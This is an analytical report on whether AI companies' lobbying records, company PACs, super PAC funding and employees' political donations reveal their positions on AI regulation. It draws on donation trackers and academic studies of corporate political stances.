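The average gift at both Anthropic and OpenAI was between $5,000 and $6,000 per donor per candidate. Anthropic's total is larger because more of its employees gave. The exact share of each workforce that gave is unknown, but even Anthropic's 45 donors to Bores are a tiny minority of its employees.

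For forecasting, the direction of these gifts matters more than their size. Donors at all three companies favoured candidates who want AI rules, although OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed one of Wiener's bills. A measure specific to AI therefore has some of the same weakness as party lean, because it gives similar results for companies that behave differently. The number of donors might still distinguish the companies, since Anthropic has more donors and its leaders have been friendlier to regulation. But two or three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

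At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the donation total depends heavily on one person. Employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races in 2025 and 2026, and one software engineer gave $250,000 of that to Public First, a committee that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Transformer also runs a tracker of gifts to candidates and committees involved in AI policy debates. As of June 2026, it listed 44 contributions from Google employees to Wiener, worth about $80,000, and 30 to Bores, worth about $74,000. Abdul El-Sayed received the most contributions from them, 46, worth about $35,000. He was running in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary against Mallory McMorrow and Haley Stevens, who are also in the tracker. People donate in Senate primaries for many reasons, so a gift to any of the three doesn't necessarily show support for or opposition to AI rules.

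### Dollars, contributions and people

The tracker's June 2026 figures for OpenAI illustrate how much depends on the counting method. Transformer had recorded 39 contributions totaling $12.6 million. One was a $12.5 million gift from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to Leading the Future, the network that campaigns against state AI rules. Of the other 38, Wiener received 19, Bores 18 and Haley Stevens one. Readers can work out the number of separate donors from the names.

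| What is counted | Leading the Future | Wiener and Bores | Stevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $12,500,000 (99.2%) | $103,050 (0.8%) | $500 |
| Contributions | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Donors | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The 39 entries for political contributions from people at OpenAI support opposite conclusions about their views on state AI rules, depending on whether one counts dollars or contributions. The money went overwhelmingly toward opposing such rules, but most of the contributions, by a wide margin, went to politicians who wrote them.

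The gap is so wide because the law limits what an individual can give to a candidate but not to a super PAC. The limit for a candidate is $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general election together, so an engineer can give Bores no more than $7,000, however strongly they feel. Brockman's single cheque equalled the maximum donations of about 1,800 engineers.

Dollar totals are useful for measuring how much advertising a side can buy, but they are a poor measure of what a workforce believes because they mostly reflect who is rich. Counting contributions is better, but it counts some people more than once. Donors often give $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, which makes two entries, and one OpenAI employee reached the $7,000 limit for Bores in five. Counting people avoids this problem. The 37 contributions came from only 11 people, one of whom also seems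 to appear among Anthropic's donors.

Even the count of people does not show that 11 out of 13 politically active OpenAI employees want AI rules, because Transformer's tracker leaves out donations to candidates with no part in the political fight over AI. A separate Transformer analysis to the end of March found 162 OpenAI donations, about four times as many as the tracker had in June. If the two cover roughly the same period, only about a quarter of OpenAI employees' donations went to Wiener and Bores. The rest could have gone to candidates who care about AI safety, or to ordinary Democrats whom donors liked for other reasons.

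Transformer's October 2026 picture of Anthropic also depends on whether one counts dollars or contributions. The individual gifts it recorded totalled $5.29 million, nearly 60% of it from six contributions to Public First. AnthroPAC, the company PAC that Anthropic's staff fund, received nearly 60% of the contributions but only 7% of the money. Many employees paid AnthroPAC in five equal instalments of $416, each counted as a separate contribution. Unlike at OpenAI, the choice of measure doesn't reverse the conclusion, because Public First, Bores and Wiener are all on the same side. By October 2026, total contributions from Anthropic employees had risen to $263,000 for Bores and $202,000 for Wiener.

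### Leaders and staff

Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future's super PAC, half of what they had promised the network, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The tracker's OpenAI figures include only his $12.5 million, because the tracker counts donations by employer and Anna works elsewhere.

Some OpenAI researchers donated to the other side. Seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Brockman's network. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. Most donors' motives are less clear, because only their name, the amount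 and the recipient are known.

These gifts show that some staff strongly disagree with Brockman, but not how many. Employees who agreed with him had little reason to give, since his side already had far more money, so the near absence of staff gifts to Leading the Future is weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI shares his views. The disagreement probably extended beyond donors. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside the company.

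OpenAI's leaders also differ in their political donations. Mission Local found that Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced an AI safety bill in 2026, and that OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000. Measuring the leaders' ideology by donations would require deciding how much weight to give Altman's $7,000 relative to the millions from the company's president.

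At Anthropic, the leaders and employee donors are mostly on the same side. Five employees gave a total of $2.2 million to Public First, the committee that also received $1 million from Dario Amodei. But Tom Brown, a co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*). Brown's earlier donations had not gone to Republicans, and the change came as Anthropic was trying to improve relations with the Trump administration. He may have been expressing his own politics or helping the company, and the filings don't show which.

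The same doubt applies to Google. The tracker's June figures include six gifts to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, mostly from executives. Two of the donors, Kent Walker and Karan Bhatia, run much of Google's work with governments. Walker gave $3,500 to Ricketts and the same amount to Haley Stevens, a Democrat. People in such jobs have to stay on good terms with politicians in both parties, so their gifts are probably a worse guide to their beliefs than an engineer's gift to Bores.

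Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University who studies companies' political activity in new industries, told Mission Local that the staff donors are a subset of workers. They have strong opinions, the information to act on them, money to give and presumably secure jobs. Employees who are on visas, have less money or have skills in less demand may hold other views, or hold the same views but have more reason to keep quiet.

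### What surveys of AI staff have asked

A survey could fix much of this, and Anthropic has shown that an AI company can get many of its employees to answer one. In August 2026 it asked its staff and 10,980 US adults largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

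The 1,334 staff who answered came from every department, so the survey covered far more than the safety researchers who are prominent among donors. But it was an internal poll, and the company did not weight the answers to match its workforce, as PyTorchKR noted. If enthusiasts were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate how much progress the average employee expects.

The questions covered five topics: what AI can do, how fast people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose jobs will find new ones. None covered regulation or the risk of a catastrophe. Expecting AI to become very powerful doesn't necessarily mean wanting strict rules for it. Some people who expect this surely do want such rules, but someone who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries within four years might think that a law delaying it by a year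 would lead to many deaths.

Sacher and colleagues found that employees and the public disagreed much more about how capable AI will become than about the effects of that capability. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Something similar could be true of regulation. Employees and the public might want the same rules for a given level of danger and differ only over how soon that danger will arrive.

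Anthropic earlier surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about how they used its AI model, Claude, in their work. The first item on the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, was the respondent's name. A survey that collects names would be a poor way to find out whether staff disagreed with the company's position on a bill, though it is reasonable for studying working habits, especially if the researchers want to follow up with interviews.

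Anthropic has studied the public's politics more than its employees'. In late 2025 it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes, fears and views on regulation for the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Asking employees the same questions about regulation would cost little. But the survey would have to include several companies to be useful to a forecaster, since results from Anthropic alone can't show how its staff differ from OpenAI's or Google's. An outside body would have to run it and keep the answers anonymous. It should ask about particular rules, such as a yearly audit, because general questions about regulation produced such confusing results among founders.

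Until someone does this, a forecaster can measure the party lean of AI companies' employees fairly well, but can observe their views on AI rules mainly through the few who donate.

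## Do employees' politics shape what companies do in other industries?

There are too few frontier AI developers to show whether a workforce's politics changes what its company asks of government. In other industries, researchers can compare hundreds of companies over many years. They have found that companies with more Democratic employees tend to take more liberal positions in public. But the link is weak, and it may exist largely because employees choose companies they already agree with.

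### Nearly 10,000 public stances

Conway and colleagues have assembled the most complete data on companies' public positions. The data cover 836 companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies, at some point between January 2008 and June 2025. The researchers collected news-agency stories and press releases that mentioned one of these companies and one of nine issues: climate change, LGBTQ rights, gender, race, the minimum wage, immigration, abortion, guns and voting rights. They chose issues on which the Democratic and Republican platforms disagree.

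The researchers used language models to find the stories in which a company or its chief executive took a side, and to label that side liberal or conservative. They read a random sample of 200 results and judged that 7 were not real stances. They also estimated that they had missed about 9% of the stances companies took. Errors of that size shouldn't matter much for averages across hundreds of companies.

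Most of the 9,917 stances had little to do with legislation. In about 73%, a company publicised something it had done or planned to do in its own operations, such as raising wages. In another 24%, it took a position or backed a cause without giving a business reason. Companies cited their own interests to support a policy in only 3% of the stances, or about 300. Caterpillar's chief technology officer did this in 2013, when she urged Congress to pass immigration reform so the company could recruit skilled workers.

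The stances were also overwhelmingly liberal. The liberal share was lowest for the minimum wage, at 86%, and above 98% for climate change, race, voting and LGBTQ rights. With so few conservative stances, the data mostly show which companies speak up for liberal causes more often, and are little help in explaining why a company would pick one side over the other.

The researchers counted each company's liberal stances in each year, then used a regression to estimate how that count varies with the Democratic share of employees, executives, directors or consumers, holding the other three groups' shares constant. The regression also adjusts for industry and year, and for the company's revenue and headcount, because large companies make far more public statements than small ones. For employees, executives and directors, the Democratic share is the number of registered Democrats divided by the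 total number of registered Democrats and Republicans. For consumers, it is an estimate based on who follows the company on Twitter.

The researchers found no significant link between employees' politics and companies' stances on climate change, which accounts for 63% of all stances, but they did find one on the other eight issues. A workforce that was 10 percentage points more Democratic was associated with 0.021 more liberal stances a year, about 8% of the average. That percentage is calculated from the figure for consumers, 0.22, which the researchers put at 86% of the average. This implies an average of about 0.256 stances a year (0.22 ÷ 0.86).

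| Group that is 10 points more Democratic | Extra liberal stances a year, excluding climate | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 0.22 | 86% |
| Employees | 0.021 | 8% |
| Executives | Between 0.009 and 0.021 | 4% to 8% |
| Directors | 0.009 | 4% |

At that rate, a company whose workforce is 10 points more Democratic than a rival's would take one extra liberal stance about every 48 years. The rows are hard to compare, though, because 10 points is one director on a ten-member board but 5,000 employees in a workforce of 50,000. One more Democratic director is therefore associated with nearly half as large a difference in stances as 5,000 more Democratic employees.

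### Comparing a company with its own past

All these figures come from comparing companies that differ in many ways nobody measured. For example, a company with a decades-old liberal reputation could attract liberal applicants because of that reputation, and issue liberal statements for reasons unrelated to its current staff.

Economists deal with this problem by adding company fixed effects to the regression. These give each company its own baseline, so the estimate depends only on how a company changes relative to its own average. Anything about the company that stays the same throughout the period doesn't affect the estimate. Here are two invented companies.

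| Company | Year | Democratic share of staff | Liberal stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2015 | 70% | 6 |
| X | 2020 | 80% | 6 |
| Y | 2015 | 40% | 1 |
| Y | 2020 | 40% | 1 |

Company X has many more Democrats than Company Y and takes five more stances a year. Between 2015 and 2020, X's workforce became 10 points more Democratic, but its number of stances didn't change. Y's workforce and number of stances both stayed the same. Employees' politics therefore looks like a strong predictor when the two companies are compared with each other, but its estimated effect is zero with company fixed effects, which use only changes within each company.

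When Conway and colleagues added company fixed effects to the real data, most of the links lost statistical significance, but the link with directors' politics remained significant. The researchers think companies that take liberal stances attract liberal employees and executives, who don't necessarily cause the stances.

Employees may still have an influence that the study missed, because the data on them are poorly suited to the test. The voter records begin in 2018, so for earlier years the researchers gave each person the party in their earliest record. Before 2018, a company's measured politics could therefore change when people joined or left, but not when employees switched parties. The researchers found voter records for only about 41% of the employees they looked for. Noise like this tends to push estimates towards zero, especially when the evidence comes from small changes over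 time. One appointment can shift a small board by 10 points, so an effect may be easier to detect for boards.

The evidence on leaders isn't entirely consistent either. In a separate test, the researchers followed companies for three years before and after a new arrival increased the number of registered Democrats among their leaders. In the year of the arrival, companies took an average of 0.34 additional liberal stances if the newcomer was a top executive (65 cases), an increase of 47% relative to the average, but the effect soon faded. The researchers found no clear effect after 50 similar arrivals on boards, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a doubling. This test therefore points to executives, whereas the earlier method pointed to directors. Leaders probably influence what a company says in public, but it is unclear which leaders matter most.

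Employees' politics also probably don't explain the biggest change in the data. The average company took about 0.5 stances a year until 2018, 2.0 in 2021 and 0.7 in 2024. Workforces don't change that much in three years and then change back. The researchers found that the number of stances on an issue jumped in months when news coverage or Google searches about it peaked, but not after advocacy groups campaigned against particular companies. Public statements seem to depend a great deal on the political setting, and more on general attention to an issue than on pressure on one company.

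### Social issues and rules on a company's own product

None of the nine issues is technology regulation. A software company that criticises a state's abortion law may annoy some customers and politicians, but it can keep selling the same software.

Companies' public stances are only weakly linked to their lobbying, which also limits what these results can show about AI bills. Conway and colleagues found that 10% more spending on lobbying went with 3.1% more political donations but only 0.7% more stances. Donations peak before elections, and lobbying is heaviest in the middle of a presidential term, when Congress and the agencies are busiest, but public stances follow neither pattern.

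The minimum wage is probably the issue most similar to a costly rule on a company's own business, and 14% of stances on it were conservative, including Uber's appeal against a British ruling that its drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage. Companies may become less liberal as an issue gets more expensive for them, but cost can't be the whole explanation. 10% of stances on abortion were also conservative, and abortion law costs most employers much less than a higher minimum wage.

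For most companies, the results on social issues are probably an upper limit on how much employees' politics affects lobbying. If it hardly affects low-stakes statements, it should affect high-stakes lobbying positions even less. AI developers could be an exception, because their researchers know a lot about AI and some of them joined because of AI's risks. Managers may give these researchers' opinions on AI rules more weight than a bank's managers give employees' opinions on guns or voting law, where the employees have no special knowledge. However, party registration would be a poor measure of the researchers' opinions.

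Disney spoke out against a Florida law restricting classroom discussion of sexual orientation, reportedly at its employees' urging, and was drawn into a political feud, according to Axios' *Corporate America's leftward shift* (2024). Florida's governor pushed to eliminate the company's special tax district. Employees can evidently get a company to say something against its interests, at least occasionally, but other companies may have learned from Disney to keep quiet.

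### Do employees follow their bosses?

Political donations are more closely related to lobbying than public statements are. In *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, Stuckatz (2021) linked donations by employees at 12,737 listed US companies to donations by the companies' PACs between 2003 and 2018. He found that 16.7% of employee donations went to candidates whom the employer's PAC also supported, so most employee donations don't show which politicians the company wants to support.

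Where employees and PACs did support the same politicians, the employees often seem to have had the company's interests in mind. Both executives and ordinary staff gave more to politicians whom the PAC supported. The overlap was strongest for powerful, moderate politicians who were especially valuable to the employer. People who donate purely out of conviction would have little reason to favour such politicians. When a PAC quickly moved its money from one party to the other, the party balance of employees' donations also changed modestly, which suggests that companies have some influence on their staff's donations.

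Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2017), in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, studied companies in the S&P 1500 stock index between 1999 and 2014. After adjusting for the company, the candidate and the election, they estimated that employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported with donations as to other candidates.

Shared interests could produce the same pattern. A coal company's chief executive and its miners may both support a politician who favours coal, without either influencing the other. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at what happened when the chief executive changed. If the new one supported different candidates, employees tended to redirect their donations to match. The same happened when the previous chief executive had retired or died, and those departures are unlikely to be a response to politics. Employees'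 donations had not been moving in the new direction before the change.

The link was five times as strong at companies that reported spending money to urge their own people to support or oppose a candidate. At the coal company Murray Energy, the candidates the chief executive backed received 95.5% of their donations from employees within a week of his appeals. Babenko and colleagues could neither prove nor rule out coercion. Some employees may have learned something useful from their boss, and others may have donated to stay on good terms with him. Either way, employee donations partly measure the politics of the people in charge.

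In the published version of their research, Fedaseyeu and his co-authors (2020) also reported that share returns were significantly higher when candidates backed by chief executives won than when candidates backed by employees won. This suggests that chief executives' donations track shareholders' interests better than employees' donations do, which is a reason to give them more weight when forecasting what a company will want from government. However, a chief executive can still put personal politics ahead of profit.

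Fedaseyeu, Babenko and Zhang found that employees whose donations were at odds with the chief executive's politics were more likely to leave, but could not separate resignations from firings. Such departures would make a workforce politically more like its leaders over time, even if nobody changed their mind.

Top executives sort themselves by party as well. Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2022), in *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, matched the highest-paid executives of S&P 1500 companies to voter records from 2008 to 2022. Two executives were 22% more likely to work at the same company if they were from the same party. Executives whose party differed from their team's majority were 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave, compared with an average departure rate of 10.9%. After 2016 this effect was more than four times as large as before. New arrivals were also more likely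 to share the majority's politics.

More uniform teams should make leaders' ideology easier to measure, since one executive's party is a better guide to the others'. But 39% of executives in the same data had donated to both parties, so donations alone would often leave their own party unclear. Axios reported in October 2024 that executives' donations had been moving to the left, but the underlying research left out executives who never donate. It also covered only the years before 2023, so it missed most of the recent backlash against companies that take political positions.

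### What employees can refuse to fund

Employees have little formal power over their company's PAC. Government-relations specialists generally control these committees, and employees influence them mainly by leaving the company or refusing to donate, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Will Big Business Protect Democracy?* (2022).

Refusing to donate does have an effect. A PAC that wants access to whoever holds power has to give to both parties, but many of its donors support only one. Li (2018), in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, examined real donations and found that people held back money when their PAC gave to politicians from the other party. She used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in giving between donors whose PAC had given to the other party and other donors. This method removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as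 a general fall in donations after an election.

That method is convincing only if donors have some idea where their PAC's money goes, so Li surveyed corporate PAC donors and found that they did know how their PACs divided contributions between the parties. An experiment within the survey gave the same result as the donation records. Li concluded that donors' partisanship limits how much these PACs can raise, and may help explain why interest groups give much less to campaigns than the law allows.

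A company with mostly Democratic employees may therefore have trouble funding a PAC that gives generously to Republicans. But the PAC may still divide its money between the parties, with less to give, instead of adopting the employees' views.

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, employees and other groups had an unusually good opportunity to influence corporate PACs. Many large companies announced changes to their political giving. Li and DiSalvo (2023), in *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, found that companies with more Democratic employees, consumers and shareholders were more likely to publicly refuse to donate to Republicans who had objected to certifying the election result. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to employees, because their politics tend to resemble those of the company's customers.

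Company PACs' giving usually differs considerably from the politics of the workforce. In the data that Li and DiSalvo compiled on 280 Fortune 500 companies, an average of 54% of employee donors were Democrats, but only 37% of PAC contributions went to Democrats. The 17-point gap is only a rough guide, because it compares a share of people with a share of money. It still suggests that a forecaster who inferred a PAC's giving from the politics of the company's employee donors would often overestimate the share going to Democrats.

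Employee pressure can also change how a company seeks influence without changing its aims. LSE's *Stakeholder activism can have a big influence on corporate political donations* (2022) warns that companies can move to less visible methods if PAC donations become too controversial. An employee campaign might then appear to succeed because the donations stopped, while the company pursued the same aims through lobbyists or trade associations.

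### When staff and lobbyists want different things

A company could take liberal positions to please its staff while lobbying for lower taxes and lighter regulation. In 2022, political scientists surveyed business leaders to find out how often such conflicts occur. They contacted nearly 10,000 people in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods in the US, and 699 (7%) replied. About 320 of them worked at for-profit companies, and most of those managed other employees.

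The researchers asked respondents which party their company was closer to overall, and which it was closer to on its most important domestic policy issue. It was uncommon for a company to lean Democratic overall but side with Republicans on its top issue. The researchers had expected many companies to be split this way, with their staff making them lean Democratic overall. About three-quarters of respondents who saw their company as closer to Democrats overall said the same about its top issue.

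The kind of issue made a large difference, however.

| Company's top issue | Closer to Republicans on it | Closer to Democrats on it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy or regulation | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| Anything else, such as diversity, health care or the environment | 9% | 64% | 27% |

AI safety rules presumably fall in the first row, so on this evidence an AI company would probably want lighter regulation even if most of its employees were Democrats. That fits the earlier survey of technology founders, who mostly supported Democrats but opposed tight regulation of business. But the first row combines taxes, inflation, bank rules and many other issues, and an AI company might see a safety rule as closer to an environmental issue than to a tax.

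Respondents could also have been wrong about their companies. Democrats and Republicans both tended to say their company shared their party, so some were probably projecting. The survey was anonymous, which may have encouraged honesty but prevented the researchers from checking the answers against the companies' lobbying. 2022 was also close to the peak of liberal statements by large companies, so the same survey might have different results now.

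Given those limits, the answers suggest that employees are only one of several sources of pressure. Overall, respondents saw employees as pushing the company towards the Democrats, but they said much the same about chief executives, other executives and boards, though most saw no push in either direction from any of these groups. Their view of the company's politics also matched their view of the board's politics (a correlation of 0.79) more closely than their view of the employees' politics (0.56).

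### What carries over to AI companies

None of the stock-index samples included OpenAI or Anthropic. The data on public stances included Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and the first three were among the most vocal companies. But all four employ far more people than OpenAI or Anthropic, and larger companies take public stances much more often. Companies with more than 100,000 employees averaged 2.6 stances a year, compared with 0.3 for companies with fewer than 10,000.

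Party differences between AI companies' workforces are also too small to be of much use in forecasting. If one AI company's employees were 5 points more Democratic than another's, and the link for large companies applied to AI companies, the two would differ by about 0.01 liberal stances a year, or 4% of the average. A forecaster could not detect that in a few years of AI bills. If employees do affect AI companies' stances, their specific views on AI are more likely to matter than their party.

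Leaders may matter even more at AI companies than at the average large company. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei co-founded the companies they run, while a typical large listed company has a hired chief executive who answers to a wide range of shareholders. Employees of AI companies also have less power over their leaders' political spending than Li's findings about PACs might suggest. They can refuse to fund a company PAC, but they can't stop Greg Brockman from giving his own money to a super PAC.

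The research on donations gives forecasters a reason to be careful about treating the politics of Anthropic's leaders and employees as independent evidence that the company will support AI rules. Its leaders and employee donors mostly support candidates and groups that want such rules, but some employees may have followed Amodei's lead, and others may have joined because they already agreed with him. If so, counting both groups would partly count the same evidence twice.

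At OpenAI, by contrast, several employees donated against Brockman's network. The research on chief executives would predict the opposite, although Brockman is the company's president, not its chief executive. This disagreement should make the influence of staff easier to separate from that of leaders. If OpenAI consistently opposes the rules those employees support, their views probably have little effect on its stance. If it comes to accept such rules, the employees may have had some influence, but a forecaster would first need to check whether OpenAI's business interests or the political setting had changed.

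## What do lobbying reports, company PACs and campaign money show?

Most of the donations discussed so far came from individuals, who may disagree with their employers. Companies also report their lobbying to Congress, run PACs, give money to super PACs and nonprofits, and submit comments to federal agencies. Records of these activities should be better evidence of a company's stance than its employees' party registration. But several of them show only how much effort a company puts into influencing policy, and some of the largest sums are not company money.

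### What a lobbying report leaves out

Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both lobby on export controls, which restrict the countries that can buy advanced chips. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter controls and Nvidia for looser ones. Their lobbying reports don't show this difference because such reports don't include the side a company took.

The issues that companies list can also be vague. For April to June 2026, Anthropic listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other topics, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. A company could have reported the same topics and meetings whether it wanted strict safety standards or none. Google was more specific in late 2025, when it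 lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). With a list of bills, a forecaster can look for the company's letters or public statements about them.

Companies also report a single spending total for all their issues. In early 2026, Microsoft's lobbyists worked on tax, digital trade and software patents as well as AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying that quarter included matters related to its dispute with the Pentagon. So even at a company that works only on AI, a rise in lobbying may have little to do with safety rules.

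The table below compares two recent quarters. The 2025 figures come from Axios, including its article *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2026 figures come from *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 | Approximate change |
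|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million | +3% |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million | −1% |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million | −1% |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.69 million | +35% |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $1.97 million | +97% |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million | −34% |
| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.2 million | +30% |

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta also spent the most of the big technology companies in July to September 2026, at $5.9 million. Lobbying spending by Meta, Amazon and Google has hardly grown, while Anthropic's has grown much faster. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, the year it began lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s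 lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and more than nine times that in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026, so their monthly spending in 2026 was about 2.7 times the average for the previous two years.

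POGO's figures are higher than those in the table. Its total for April to June works out at about $6.1 million, while the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have included the reports that outside lobbying firms file separately. The trend is probably more reliable than the exact amounts.

Anthropic outspent both OpenAI and Nvidia on lobbying in the second quarter, and it has backed some AI safety bills. A forecaster who treated lobbying money as a measure of opposition would rank Anthropic as the most hostile to regulation of the three. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the lobbying totals don't support this.

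High spending shows that a company thinks it has a lot at stake. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid a combined 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress.

### Company PACs give to both parties

A company PAC's filings show whom the company chose to support, which a lobbying report does not. In the 2016 election cycle, employees of Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple gave $2.4 million directly to candidates and causes tied to a party, and more than 80% of it went to Democrats. The Democratic share falls to 60% when company PAC money is included, according to the Benton Institute's *Tech cash skews to Democrats*.

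The PACs must therefore have given a much smaller share of their money to Democrats than the staff did. If the PACs gave about as much as the staff, and the staff gave exactly 80% of their money to Democrats, the PACs would have to have given 40% for the combined share to be 60%. The true figure depends on how much the PACs gave, but 40% would be close to the 37% average for PACs of the Fortune 500 companies that Li and DiSalvo studied.

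Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2016, so a PAC that wanted access to powerful politicians had to give to Republicans, whatever its donors thought. How a PAC divides its money between the parties is therefore weak evidence of the company's ideology, and even weaker evidence of its stance on a bill. A company may give to a committee chair because it supports the chair's AI bill, or because it wants a meeting to argue against it.

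Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have had PACs for years. Anthropic also has one, AnthroPAC, but OpenAI does not appear to. AnthroPAC is still small. According to Transformer's October figures, it had received about $370,000 from staff, enough to give 37 candidates the legal maximum for both a primary and a general election. Li found that donors give less when a PAC supports the other party, which could make it hard for a PAC with mostly Democratic donors to grow while giving to both parties.

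OpenAI lobbies but has no PAC, which is common among organisations that lobby and is not a sign that it cares less about policy. Between 1998 and 2018, about 34,000 US organisations lobbied without making PAC contributions, about 9,500 made contributions without lobbying, and only 3,427 did both. Those 3,427 included many of the biggest spenders and accounted for about three-quarters of lobbying money. A forecaster who looked only at PACs would still miss most of the organisations that lobby.

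### Who pays for the super PACs?

A former Facebook policy official told Michigan Public that in earlier elections most of Silicon Valley's political money came from executives' personal donations and company PACs. In 2026 much more of it went through super PACs and nonprofits. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put the total from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million by late September. That total is a fair measure of the industry's political effort, but it combines companies with individuals and includes donors who disagree about regulation.

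Leading the Future, which wants light national rules in place of state ones, started in August 2025. It pays for campaigns through two affiliated super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $50.8 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Nearly all of it came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave $12.5 million each.

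Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that Leading the Future raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and their investment firm. Smaller donors include the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). OpenAI isn't on CNBC's list of donors. The network's known link to OpenAI is through the Brockmans and investors who own part of OpenAI, though journalists often describe the network as OpenAI's.

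The network told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, more than twice the amount it had reported to the election authorities. Most of the difference may be pledges, and donors can change their minds, as Brockman did about his second $25 million.

Public First Action, on the other side, can't spend Anthropic's $20 million on elections, but it can spend other donors' money on them. CNBC reported that the group had raised $80 million by the end of June, so up to $60 million of that was free of Anthropic's condition. Axios reported that it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its affiliate that supports Democrats, in the second quarter.

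Anthropic's condition may therefore have had little effect on how much the group could spend on elections. If the group would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's $20 million freed up other money for campaigns. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check whose money paid for which campaign. Its leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also donated. Jobs and Democracy PAC received another $3.3 million that quarter from Public First PAC, a super PAC that does disclose its donors and raised much of its money from Anthropic's executives and staff. About three-quarters of the money from these two sources came from the nonprofit, with no public record of the original donors.

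Meta funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and Meta and Google jointly fund another that focuses on California's legislature, according to Michigan Public. The companies themselves decided to spend this money, so it is better evidence of their priorities than an executive's personal gift. But much of it goes to state races, which totals for congressional elections leave out.

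| Whose money | Examples |
|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic's $20 million to Public First Action; Meta's payments to its state super PACs; Perplexity's gift to Leading the Future |
| Leaders and investors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each to Leading the Future; Greg and Anna Brockman, $12.5 million each; Dario Amodei, $1 million to Public First PAC |
| Employees | Many small gifts to AnthroPAC; researchers' gifts to Guardrails Alliance |
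| Undisclosed donors | Much of the other $60 million that Public First Action had raised by June |

Elon Musk spent $446 million on the midterms, according to *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026). That is more than twice what the Campaign Legal Center counted for its whole group of AI donors. Musk has many other political causes, so the sum doesn't measure his spending on AI policy, and it is even weaker evidence of what xAI wants from an AI bill.

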